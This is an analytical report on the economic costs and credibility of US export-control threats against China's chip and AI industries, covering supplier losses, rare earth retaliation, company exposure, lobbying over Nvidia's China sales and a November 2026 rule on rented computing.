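Crosignani and his co-authors collected the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that Washington had put on its export control lists, then used a database of business relationships to find their American suppliers. They compared these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but to customers not on the lists. The comparison helps separate the effect of the controls from anything that affected all exporters to China, such as the tariffs of 2018 and 2019.

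The share-price estimate covers 156 suppliers and 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022. It is based on how far each supplier's shares departed from their usual relationship with the market, from ten days before an announcement to twenty days after. The shares lost 2.5% on average, mostly within a few days. That is $857 million per supplier, or about $130 billion in total.

A share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, so the $130 billion is a one-time fall in value and cannot be added to ITIF's figure for annual lost sales. It is also spread over a dozen years of announcements, each of which closed off only some customers. A total cut-off would affect more trade at once, but investors have had years to anticipate one, so part of the loss may already be reflected in share prices.

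The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6% and their staff by 6.6% over the following three years, compared with similar firms. Operating profit fell by a quarter of its usual level. Banks reduced term loans to these firms, charged higher interest and lent for shorter periods, but left credit lines unchanged. Investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

For these yearly comparisons, Crosignani and colleagues kept a supplier only if its customer's first listing was also the one that hurt its shares most. This filter excluded 17 of the 156 cases and may make the losses look somewhat larger, because it selects firms partly by how badly the controls hurt them. They report similar but less precise results without the filter.

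The suppliers found no replacement customers. In the three years after a listing, they had no more American customers than before, and no larger share of customers in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia or Europe. They also ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and started 60% to 68% fewer new ones, perhaps because they feared that these customers would be listed next or would pass the goods on to a listed company. A narrow control can therefore cost much more than the sales it prohibits, and estimating the cost of a total cut-off by scaling up from narrow controls may count some losses twice.

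CSIS's *Collateral Damage* called this the only prominent study so far to put numbers on the harm to American chip firms. The study is still the best evidence on lost customers, but it covers many industries besides chips, and most of its cases predate the AI boom.

### Whether lost sales reduce research

The ITIF model depends on the claim that less revenue means less research. Andreas Schumacher, a visiting fellow at CSIS, tested a similar claim on the 30 companies in a leading American index of chip shares. He used what their managers had told investors to sort the companies into those affected by the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, those affected by the October 2022 controls, and those affected by neither. He then compared their research spending and patent applications in the two years before and after each measure.

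| Controls | Research spending, affected firms | Research spending, other firms | Patent applications, affected firms | Patent applications, other firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, Huawei | up about 30% | up about 30% | up 21% | up 12% |
| October 2022 | up 68% | up 27% | Too early to count | Too early to count |

Schumacher also found no case in which managers said that the 2019 restrictions had reduced innovation. The 2022 controls covered chips for AI data centres, so they affected companies selling into the fastest-growing part of the market. Schumacher himself offers this as an explanation for the 68% rise in those companies' research spending. The rise does not mean that export controls increase research, and it might have been even larger without them.

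The sample also includes only companies that were in the index in September 2024, so it would miss any firm that the controls had damaged badly enough to drop out. The averages give a small company the same weight as Nvidia, and two years is a short time in an industry that plans products far ahead.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Crosignani and his co-authors found lower revenue and fewer staff but no clear fall in investment, and they did not report research spending. A company can lose sales and cut staff while still protecting investment and research. Together, the studies suggest that ITIF's estimate of lost sales is more reliable than its estimate of a $14 billion fall in research spending, at least while demand elsewhere is strong.

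People who accept that profits fall still disagree about how much it matters. In *Back & Forth 5*, Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, calls the controls a self-inflicted wound for a country that wants leverage over China, because they make China more independent. In the same exchange, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS accept that American firms lose sales because of the controls, but reply that the firms' position relative to competitors matters more, and that it would be worse if a foreign supplier filled the gap and helped China catch up. If that is right, persuading allies to join a cut-off also reduces the harm to American industry.

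### Customers who look for another supplier

Some customers had alternatives even before the 2022 controls. By 2020, according to Steinfeld, foreign toolmakers were reportedly advertising equipment as free of American export rules, and Boston Consulting Group estimated that China could find other suppliers for 70% of the chip technology it got from the United States. The New York Fed study found that foreign companies already supplying the listed Chinese firms earned more after the listings, particularly those in countries allied with the United States. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, Beijing has long pressed Chinese manufacturers to design American chips out of their products. A manufacturer that has redesigned a circuit board around another chip has little reason to change it back when a ban ends.

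Customers outside China, such as an Indian phone maker or a Brazilian carmaker, might also prefer a supplier that Washington can't order to stop selling, but nobody has measured how many would. The possible loss is large because most of the industry's customers are outside China. American chipmakers sold about $241 billion of chips to them in 2024. Losing a tenth of those sales would cost $24 billion a year, nearly a third of what ITIF expects from losing China completely.

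The risk is probably small for advanced AI chips, because buyers have few alternatives and the foreign direct product rule covers most of them. It is larger for ordinary chips and simpler tools, which several countries make. The risk would also depend on the reason for the cut-off. Customers in Europe or Japan might accept a cut-off after an invasion of Taiwan as an emergency measure, but one in a tariff dispute might convince them that they could be cut off too.

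### Retaliation with rare earths

Some widely quoted figures measure how much production uses rare earths, not how much a country would lose without them. The International Energy Agency said Chinese restrictions could put $6.5 trillion of production outside China at risk, according to Semafor's *China rare-earth export curbs risk $6.5 trillion in production* (2026). NAM's *Study*, from an American manufacturers' association, reports that cars, other transport and electronics make up almost 85% of that total. For the United States alone, Bloomberg Law's *Xi Has $1.2 Trillion Rare Earths Leverage Ahead of Trump Visit* (2026) gives a figure of $1.2 trillion, or 4% of national output. The United States would lose that much only if every factory in those industries closed.

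Bogmans and co-authors, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated the effects of a lasting 80% fall in the supply of rare earths and the magnets made from them. They added rare earths to a table that shows what each of 405 American industries buys from the others. In the model, a shortage of magnets reduces car production, so carmakers buy less from their other suppliers and businesses pay more for vehicles.

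In the IMF team's model, American output falls by 1.5% within a year, and car production by 9%. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily manufacturers can replace rare earths with something else, accounts for 97% of the difference between the model's worst and mildest results. In one test it is 0.015, so a 10% rise in the relative price of rare earths reduces their relative use by only 0.15%. Over more than five years, manufacturers can redesign their products, and the average loss in the six countries studied falls to 0.006% of output.

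Aguilar and co-authors, in a paper for the European Central Bank, modelled a milder case that they think Beijing could sustain, in which China restricts exports about as severely as it did in April and May 2025, but for 18 months. Eighteen months is long enough to use up Western stocks, estimated in press reports at two to six months of supply, but too short for most customers to develop alternatives. In their three models, the United States loses 0.3% to 0.6% of output, or about 2% if China stops nearly all exports and substitution is very difficult.

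The simplest of the three models shows why the loss grows so quickly. It treats the economy as one factory that uses rare earths and everything else. Let α be the share of spending that goes on rare earths, and r the fraction of the normal supply that still arrives. With an elasticity of 0.1, output as a fraction of its normal level is

(α r⁻⁹ + 1 − α)^(−1/9).

Aguilar and colleagues set α at 0.0003, or three cents in every hundred dollars. The formula then gives these losses:

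| Fall in rare earth supply | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.1% |
| 40% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 8.1% |

The last figure is not believable, because most of the economy can carry on without rare earths, and the paper's own estimate for a near-total ban is much lower. But the pattern supports Fishman's advice to build just enough supply outside China. If new mines or stockpiles reduced the shortage from 50% to 40%, the loss would fall by about four-fifths.

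These results also cast doubt on the figure Fishman cites, a 2.2% fall in output from losing 30% of the supply of neodymium alone. The IMF team modeled a much larger cut in the supply of every rare earth and found a smaller loss. They add that even their estimated losses are about ten times those in a recent study of single minerals that used US Geological Survey data.

Estimates for narrower restrictions are far lower. USGS (2024) calculated that a total ban on Chinese gallium and germanium, which some chips contain, would reduce American output by $3.4 billion. The investment bank Macquarie estimated that Chinese controls on several rare earths and gallium would cost just over $1 billion in a year, according to The Northern Miner's *China minerals curb could cost US GDP $1B*. The United States bought only $120 million of rare earths from China in 2024.

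Other kinds of retaliation have no dollar estimate. CSIS notes that Intel gave up its $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower in 2023 after Chinese regulators withheld approval. In a complete break, Beijing could also act against American companies' factories and sales in China, many of which have nothing to do with chips.

### Retaliation against lost sales

US national output is about $30 trillion a year, judging by Bloomberg's percentages. A loss of 0.3% to 0.6% is therefore $90 billion to $180 billion a year, 1.5% is $450 billion, and 2% is $600 billion. In ITIF's full-separation scenario, sales fall by $77 billion. American output would fall by less, because part of the price of each chip pays for manufacturing in Taiwan and other work abroad.

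In the earlier hypothetical example, retaliation caused half of the harm to the issuing state. On these figures, with lost sales counted in full, retaliation accounts for 54% of the harm in the mildest rare earth case and 85% in the IMF's case. Its share would be higher still for an AI hardware cut-off, which would cost far less than $77 billion in chip sales. A government that wants its threat believed would therefore gain more by securing a supply of magnets than by compensating chipmakers.

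Over ten years, however, the two kinds of loss could end up similar in size. The rare earth loss would shrink as mines open and engineers redesign motors, while the lost chip sales would continue and slowly grow, adding up to more than $800 billion by ITIF's figures. But a president deciding whether to carry out a threat would probably care most about the first year. Western stocks of rare earths would run out within months, while a rival cut off from new chips would keep the ones it has, so the issuing state might suffer serious harm before its rival did.

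China has its own reasons for restraint. It could use a severe ban only once, because other countries would develop alternative supplies and keep them. Smugglers and traders in third countries have also weakened its past restrictions. However, the European Central Bank paper finds that China could gain from a partial ban in the short term, because scarcity raises the prices its companies receive. That makes early retaliation easier for China.

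### What the AI boom changes

ITIF based its forecast on past growth, and the forecast now looks too low. Its figures imply a world chip market of about $825 billion in 2029, although ITIF says in its introduction that it expects the market to exceed $1 trillion by 2030. If American firms kept 48% of a $1 trillion market, their revenue would be about $480 billion. Losing the Chinese market would then cut that revenue by about 18%, compared with 21% in ITIF's model. The dollar loss would be the same, but the industry could bear it more easily.

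A ban costs the seller less money only if other customers buy the chips, and for advanced AI chips they would. Limited memory and packaging restrict how many Nvidia and its competitors can make, and American customers want more than they can get. Washington's condition that H200 exports must not delay American orders assumes that a sale to China can take a chip away from an American customer. While the shortage lasts, a ban on AI chips costs the seller little more than any extra that Chinese buyers would have paid. Chips made specially for China, such as the H20, are an exception. Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025.

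The AI boom does much less to make up for lost sales of ordinary chips. About $24 billion of the loss in ITIF's model comes from analogue chips, sensors, microcontrollers and other simple parts. If a Chinese carmaker stops buying these parts, a data centre in Texas will not buy them instead. The New York Fed study found that suppliers could not replace the customers they lost, and that probably still holds for the companies that make these parts.

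Toolmakers fall in between. Chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States need more machines to meet the demand for AI, and could take some that China would have bought. But China also buys machines for older types of chip, and few other customers are expanding that kind of production as quickly. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says people too often argue about toolmakers' losses without real data. The best available figure is for the Dutch company ASML, which could lose up to $9 billion in sales under the MATCH Act.

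If AI spending fell sharply, Nvidia would have chips it couldn't sell, so a threat that costs American chipmakers little in 2026 could cost them much more, and China would have a reason to wait.

The boom could also make retaliation more expensive. The IMF team's model uses American industry data from 2017, before companies began spending heavily on AI data centres. In the model, the loss of real output depends on the share of the economy made up of industries that use rare earths. Suppose computers and electronics caused 0.4 percentage points of the 1.5% loss and have since doubled their share of the economy. The loss would rise to 1.9%.

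American data centres also depend on servers and chips from Taiwan. Aguilar and co-authors expect Taiwan to lose a larger share of its output than the United States would, because electronics makes up so much of its economy. If a shortage of rare earths slowed Taiwanese factories, finished data centres in the United States could lack the equipment to fill them. Bogmans and colleagues model a restriction only on the rare earths that reach American factories, so their estimate leaves out this effect.

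A cut-off could also hurt the issuing state's economy by lowering share prices. Shares in the affected companies fell 2.5% after earlier controls. A fall of that size costs shareholders $25 billion for every $1 trillion the companies are worth, and AI has made them worth much more. The fall could be far larger if investors decided that a cut-off would end the AI boom, and households that felt poorer would spend less.

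However, the AI industry uses very little of these materials and can pay a lot for them. American chipmakers bought only about $17 million of rare earths in 2017. In a general shortage they could outbid carmakers, whose profit on each kilogram of magnets is much smaller. The car industry would then suffer most of the harm, as it does in the models. Beijing could prevent this by refusing export licences specifically for chipmaking, which would also be the most obvious retaliation for a cut-off of AI hardware. An economy that depends on AI investment probably does have more to lose, but no published model shows how much more.

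### The cost by breadth of cut-off

The table combines these estimates. ITIF does not separate advanced chips from others, so the second row uses its scenarios in which American firms lose 25% to 50% of their Chinese sales. The third row uses full separation, so it also includes ordinary chips. The table omits the New York Fed figures because they cover bans on particular customers, whatever those customers were buying.

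| What the cut-off covers | Lost sales per year | Fall in research spending per year | Chip industry jobs lost | Loss of national output per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips only | Close to zero, since Nvidia has already stopped shipping to China (measured) | None found after the 2022 controls (measured) | Unknown | Unknown |
| All advanced chips | $19–38 billion (modelled) | $3–7 billion (modelled) | 20,000–40,000 (modelled) | Unknown |
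| All chips, and chipmaking machines | Chips: $77 billion (modelled). American machines: unknown | Chips: $14 billion (modelled). Machines: unknown | Chips: over 80,000 (modelled). Machines: unknown | Unknown |
| All of these, with rare earth retaliation | As above, plus lost sales in other industries (unknown) | As above (modelled), plus any effect of retaliation (unknown) | As above (modelled), plus jobs in cars and electronics (unknown) | From retaliation alone: $90–180 billion if partial, $450–600 billion if severe (modelled) |

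## How firms' exposure shapes whether the threat is believed

A few companies would lose most of the sales in a cut-off, and their executives can talk to the officials who would have to order it. These companies differ widely in exposure, the share of their income that depends on trade with the rival. A rival judging whether Washington is bluffing therefore has reason to study Nvidia's accounts as well as forecasts of American output.

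Lobbying can undo a threat that would otherwise be believable. In the earlier moderate-trade example, the issuing state gains 30 and loses 20 by carrying out the threat. Suppose chip companies bear 15 of that 20, and their lobbying leads the government to count their losses twice. The government sees a cost of 35, which exceeds the gain of 30, and backs down. If the companies could sell two-thirds of the withheld goods to other customers, they would lose only 5. Counting that loss twice and adding the 5 borne by others gives a total cost of 15, so the rival should believe the threat again.

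### Firms have to carry out the cut-off

In their 2003 article *Imposing Sanctions*, the political scientists Clifton Morgan and Navin Bapat started from the fact that governments announce sanctions but firms have to carry them out by giving up profitable trade. A government that threatens a cut-off therefore has to influence its own companies as well as the rival. If enough companies keep selling, the rival loses less by holding out than by giving way, and the threat will fail even if the rival fully believes it.

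American law allows a civil fine of up to about twice the value of an illegal export. Suppose a seller earns $75 on an illegal $100 sale, close to the 74.8% gross margin that NVIDIA reported in November 2026. If the authorities catch the seller, it loses that profit and pays a $200 fine. On average, the sale is profitable as long as the chance of getting caught is below 27%. For a seller that earns $25 on every $100, the limit is 11%, so the most profitable hardware needs the closest policing.

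Large manufacturers also risk criminal charges and the loss of their export rights, so they have far more to lose than a small reseller. They still break the rules occasionally. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the goods, over chipmaking tools it had sent to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary.

A manufacturer can also weaken the rules while obeying them. The October 2022 controls covered chips that exceeded a certain computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia cut the A100's data-exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the modified chip to China as the A800. A year later Washington dropped the data-exchange test, and Nvidia designed the H20, which computes much more slowly than Nvidia's best chips but has fast memory, a big advantage for running trained AI models.

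Each redesign showed Beijing that a new American rule might hurt China less than it first appeared to. The redesigns also increased Nvidia's exposure in a way sales figures don't measure, because few customers outside China wanted a deliberately weakened chip.

### A ban can create the supplier that replaces you

*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) argues that a cut-off at a chokepoint can leave the issuing state's own firms worse off even after the government lifts it. In Park's model, one advanced supplier sells to two manufacturers, and two weaker suppliers are outside the market. A manufacturer can buy from a weaker supplier only after both have invested, the supplier to improve its product and the manufacturer to adapt its factory to inferior parts. In normal times, the advanced supplier keeps the weaker ones out by offering manufacturers a good enough price.

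Suppose that bringing in a second supplier costs a manufacturer 50, and that competition between suppliers then saves it 3 a year. If it values each year's savings at 90% of the previous year's, the savings are worth 30 in total, so it doesn't invest. Now suppose the advanced supplier's government bans sales for a year, and a second supplier would save the manufacturer 25 during that year. The investment is then worth 52 (25 during the ban and 27 from cheaper parts in later years), so the manufacturer invests. When the ban ends, the second supplier is still there, and the advanced one has to cut its prices to compete.

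The threat alone can have the same effect. If the investment cost 40 instead of 50, the manufacturer would make it once it thought a one-year ban was more than about 45% likely. A state that makes its threat more believable therefore also encourages the rival's companies to find other suppliers. Its own companies can foresee losing those customers, so they have a reason to lobby against the threat even if they expect the government never to carry it out.

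Park based the model on Japan's 2019 restrictions on chipmaking materials for South Korea, which by his account helped new suppliers enter a market that Japanese firms had dominated. He concludes that a chokepoint sanction needs almost complete cooperation from existing and potential suppliers. The state imposing the sanction may have to pay other countries to turn down the new business.

Park's result depends on another company being able to enter the market. The model fits AI chips reasonably well, because Huawei already makes them. It fits extreme ultraviolet machines much less well, because no company other than ASML is close to selling one. Park also assumes that production costs the advanced supplier nothing, so the supplier has no reason to look for other customers during the ban. Nvidia had plenty of other customers in 2026, so losing sales to a ban would hurt it less than the model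 implies.

### How much of each company's revenue comes from China

The companies' annual reports show very different levels of exposure:

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 21% | 17% | 13% |
| Applied Materials | 28% | 27% | 37% |
| Lam Research | 31% | 26% | 42% |
| ASML | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| TSMC | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| Micron | 11% | 14% | 12% |

The companies' financial years end at different times, and Nvidia's 2024 figure covers the year to January 2025. The companies also define a Chinese sale differently. TSMC and Micron go by where the customer has its headquarters, Nvidia by the billing address, and toolmakers by where the machine ends up, so the toolmakers' figures include sales to foreign-owned factories in China. Trends within each row are therefore more reliable than comparisons between rows.

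Toolmakers became much more dependent on sales to China after Washington and its allies began restricting those sales. Chinese chipmakers bought machines while they still could, and were also building many factories for older types of chip. China's share of revenue has since fallen to 30% at Applied Materials and 34% at Lam, according to their 2025 reports. Restrictions that a government announces early and tightens slowly can thus increase its own companies' exposure for several years, which makes further restrictions harder to threaten credibly.

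Chinese customers provided about 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2019, when Huawei was one of its largest customers, and 10% in 2021, after American rules had stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. Its total revenue still grew because other customers wanted the capacity. Losing the remaining Chinese customers would hurt TSMC but would not threaten its survival.

Two years after Beijing restricted its products in 2023, Micron reportedly decided to stop supplying memory for servers in Chinese data centres. Its South Korean competitors cannot leave the Chinese market so easily, because Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory in Xi'an and SK Hynix makes much of its ordinary memory in Wuxi. Those factories are in China but depend on American tools, so both Beijing and Washington can put pressure on the two companies.

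Sales through third countries make a firm's exposure to China harder to see. In the year to January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Large customers often use Singapore to handle their invoices, so most of that 18% is probably unrelated to China. But if Nvidia sold chips to a data centre in Malaysia that rents them to Chinese firms, that sale would also be missing from its reported China revenue.

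### Nvidia's 2%

China's purchases of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, made up $2.4 billion, or about 2%, of the $115.8 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October 2026. Nvidia's total revenue grew by about eight times that $2.4 billion from the previous quarter. The $2.4 billion excludes Nvidia's other sales in China, such as graphics cards for games.

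Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, left these chips out of the company's forecast when she announced that shipments had stopped. Reuters reports that she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's limits on H200 imports are an obvious possible reason. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

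A ban on those sales would now be easy to believe, since Nvidia has already done without them, but it would achieve very little. Nvidia's earlier accounts show that a chip cut-off does not have to become useless to become credible. Between the year to January 2022 and the year to January 2025, its sales to China rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion, but its total revenue rose faster, from $26.9 billion to $130.5 billion, so China's share fell from 26% to 13%.

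Nvidia's exposure halved while China bought more than twice as much. A company's exposure depends on what it sells everywhere else, but the rival's loss depends on how much it buys and how hard that is to replace. When a state's companies grow in other markets, its threat becomes more believable and it keeps its leverage, but if they stop selling to the rival, it loses that leverage. Nvidia's exposure fell through growth elsewhere until 2025 and through lost sales to China afterwards, mostly because of decisions in Washington and Beijing.

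Licensing conditions can limit firms' exposure while trade continues. The January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security caps shipments of an approved chip to China at half of sales in the United States, so China can account for at most a third of the two countries' combined purchases of that chip. But the cap also reduces what Washington could later withhold, and it will tighten if American customers move to newer chips.

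A company that earns little of its revenue in the rival state may still lobby for sales it hopes to make there. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, led the campaign and, according to its sources, spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. At Nvidia's average margin, a quarter with $2.4 billion of these sales would yield a gross profit of about $1.8 billion. A $10 million campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of one such quarter by 0.6 percentage points, so even a company earning 98% of its revenue elsewhere has good reason to keep lobbying.

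### The H20 ban as a test of lobbying

Washington's reversal on the H20 chip in 2025 looks like a clear victory for Nvidia. In early April, news reports said the White House had dropped a planned restriction after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, attended a dinner at Donald Trump's Florida club. Within days, however, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China. Huang kept lobbying and met Trump again in July. A few days later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

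Lobbying thus failed to prevent the ban, and it is unclear whether lobbying ended it. The trade negotiations also played a part, since Lutnick publicly linked the return of the H20 to the talks over China's rare earth restrictions. Washington also lifted its restrictions on chip design software that month. The software companies had no part in Huang's campaign, so the timing suggests that the trade negotiations mattered a great deal. AMD, which had its own restricted chip for China, received a similar promise the same week.

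The two explanations have different implications for Beijing. If Nvidia's losses changed Trump's mind, Beijing should make sure American companies have a lot to lose in China. If the rare earth restrictions were decisive, it should rely on its control of rare earth supplies. Both probably contributed, since a president who wanted to end a trade dispute would find it easier to give up a measure that a powerful American company was already asking him to drop.

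In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these Chinese sales. The later H200 arrangement put a 25% tariff on chips that entered the United States on their way to China. If that tariff had applied to the full $2.4 billion, it would have raised $600 million in the quarter. This is a tiny sum for the government, but the government now also loses income when it stops the trade. Beijing may therefore wonder whether national security or money will decide the next case.

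### How Washington made the November 2026 rule

The rule on rented computing shows that Washington will act against Nvidia's interests, but only after a long struggle. The Commerce Department filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department issued the 132-page document without first asking for comments.

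The licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies also covers customers from other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule adds together sites that an operator runs as one, so the operator cannot stay below the computing threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. The rule also covers an operator that buys chips for another purpose and later rents them to Chinese customers. According to Morrison Foerster, a foreign-made server needs a licence if it contains a covered American chip, however small the chip's share of its value.

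Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on to China. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption from this requirement, so the large American cloud providers had less reason to fight it. Another part of the rule makes it harder for some chip designers to use foreign foundries. According to TechSpot, these include Chinese designers that want TSMC to make their chips.

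The dispute centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Johnson cites reports that the company made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports, and it says it takes American export law seriously.

Commerce Department investigators began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). It summarises a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and said a senior Commerce official had given permission. Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026) adds that, according to the newspaper, the investigation then stalled.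 The newspaper relied mainly on unnamed officials. The department says it acted "strictly by the book", and as of 1 December prosecutors had announced no charges.

The politics changed within a week. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspected of working for China. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) says NPR had not verified these claims. On 13 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, the State and Defense Departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. He explained that the Commerce Department "has the pen", as quoted in Catalini and Rugaber's *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

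Three days later, BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, said in a press release that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had written this rule and directed its release. Commerce normally drafts chip rules itself and sends them to other departments for comment. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the change unprecedented. He told The Wall Street Journal that the wording of the release showed Commerce had "resisted publishing this rule to the bitter end", according to TechSpot.

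The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, however, cites two people familiar with the process who said before the announcement that Commerce was completing such a rule itself, which might help it answer its critics. The department may therefore have accepted some kind of rule but disagreed about its terms or timing. Work on a 132-page regulation is also unlikely to have started with the resignation, only four days before the announcement.

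### What Beijing could learn from the November rule

Beijing could conclude that an exposed company can delay a control for months but cannot always stop it. The delay gives Chinese companies time to move their work to other data centres or buy more chips. Public arguments between American departments also give warning, which a secret plan would not.

The scandal makes the episode weaker evidence about a future cut-off, because almost any government would have found it hard to defend Megaspeed that week. Suppose Beijing initially saw a 50% chance that Washington could override its chip companies. In ordinary times, it might expect a rule like this with a 60% chance if Washington could override them and a 20% chance if it couldn't. Seeing the rule would raise Beijing's estimate from 50% to 75%. But if the scandal raised those chances to 80% and 70%, the estimate would rise only to 53%.

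The timing is evidence about Washington's fear of Beijing's reaction as well as its relations with Nvidia. Tang points out that the administration issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping during a fragile trade truce. A government that was afraid to disturb the truce could easily have waited. But the administration might have wanted something to trade away at the summit, so the rule would be better evidence of resolve if it were still in force, and well enforced, a year later.

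The more lasting change may be in who writes the chip rules. If the Treasury and the National Security Council continue to write them, companies that built their influence at Commerce will have to rebuild it elsewhere. Beijing would then have to give less weight to corporate losses when it judges an American threat. But the next president, or the same president after a fall in share prices, could return control to Commerce, and Nvidia can hire lobbyists who know the Treasury.

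### Allied companies and the Toshiba case

Washington also needs foreign companies to take part in a cut-off. During the Cold War it worked through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in which the United States and its allies agreed on which goods to withhold from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty and made decisions unanimously. Each government licensed and policed its own companies' exports, some much more strictly than others.

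In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computer controls. CoCom rules prohibited the sale, so the sellers described the machines on the export forms as a simpler model. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal told CoCom about it in 1985, but Toshiba Machine denied it, and Japanese prosecutors acted only in 1987. The first machines sold for about $17 million. American officials thought the machines had done enormous damage to submarine defence, though Soviet submarines had already been getting quieter.

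The United States Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the whole Toshiba group. American companies that used Toshiba's parts then lobbied against the ban, and the law Congress passed in 1988 was much milder. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years but barred the parent company only from selling to the American government, with exceptions. American firms' dependence on Toshiba limited Washington's threat to punish an ally's company.

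Washington would face the same problem with ASML. Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona plant all need ASML's machines, so shutting the company out of the American market would damage the industry Washington is trying to protect. Withholding the American parts in those machines would have a similar effect. These are powerful threats, but the Dutch have some reason to doubt that Washington would carry them out fully.

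Allied toolmakers also have far more at stake in China than most Western companies had in Soviet trade. China provided more than 40% of Tokyo Electron's revenue in the year to March 2024. The controls that Japan and the Netherlands announced in 2023 left time for deliveries before they took effect and still allowed sales of many older machines. If Washington stopped American toolmakers from selling those machines and its allies did not do the same, Tokyo Electron could take some of Applied Materials' customers. Applied Materials would then have a good argument against the cut-off, which is why American toolmakers often ask for allied controls as strict as their own.

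### Whether to press the company or its government

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, ask whether a dominant state should threaten foreign companies or their government. In their opening example, Washington could press ASML to stop selling advanced machines to China, or press the Dutch government to forbid the sales. Their model, however, is about a country whose companies use technology from the dominant state's rival, such as Huawei equipment.

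Suppose a country's companies use 10 units of Huawei equipment. Each unit earns 2, plus 0.2 for every unit in use across the country, because the technology becomes more useful as more companies adopt it. With all 10 in use, the country earns 40. But if each company expects the others to give up the equipment, it thinks a unit it kept would earn only 2. The companies' combined incentive to resist would then be 20 rather than 40.

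If access to American goods is worth 25 to the companies that use Huawei, Washington can make them all drop it by threatening them individually. Their government would see that the country was losing 40, not 20, and might refuse. If the goods are instead worth only 10 to those companies but 35 to others in the same country, threatening the Huawei users would not remove all the equipment. Their government would give way, however, because it would lose 45 by refusing and 40 by agreeing. Clayton and colleagues call this second advantage slack sharing, because the dominant state can use its power over one industry to change another's behavior.

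Pressing companies separately works best when there are many of them and each ignores its effect on the others. ASML is a single large company that knows exactly what it would lose, so Washington has little of that advantage. Pressing the Dutch government looks more promising, since the Netherlands also values American security guarantees and trade in other goods. But Clayton and colleagues' model assumes that a government stays passive while a foreign power threatens its companies. They acknowledge that this assumption matters, and the Dutch prime minister's public opposition to the MATCH Act shows how unrealistic it can be.

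Beijing can use the same method against the companies that would have to carry out a cut-off. A toolmaker that alone angers Beijing may lose orders to a competitor, so each has a reason to lobby against a cut-off in Washington, Tokyo or The Hague. A joint commitment by the three governments would weaken that incentive, because no company could keep its Chinese customers by lobbying harder than the others. The commitment would also have to cover maintenance and spare parts, which toolmakers can keep selling for years after delivering the last new machine.

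## How much the rival would lose, and for how long

Even if every company obeyed an order to stop supplying China, Beijing would give way only if the cut-off hurt China more than making the concession Washington wanted. On the first day, China would lose its rented computing and the foreign engineers who service its chipmaking machines, but little else. The larger loss would build up over several years as new chips failed to arrive and factories grew more slowly, then shrink as Chinese companies learned to make replacements.

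China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That is more than the two-to-one ratio of losses a threat needed in the first hypothetical example. But the estimate covers chips of every kind across the whole economy, and a country that depends heavily on foreign phone chips might still manage without foreign AI chips.

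The table gives rough dates, assuming a total cut-off at the end of 2026. The dates are judgements, and those for machines and software are the least certain.

| What the cut-off stops | What China would still have | When the loss begins | When China might replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing | Nothing, once operators close the accounts | The same day | When it has enough chips at home, probably not before 2030 |
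| Finished AI chips | Chips it already owns, domestic output and smuggled chips | Within a year, as its computing power grows more slowly | After 2030 for chips as good as Nvidia's |
| High-bandwidth memory | The last of a foreign stockpile and a small domestic supply | Early 2027 | Partly by 2028, largely by 2030 |
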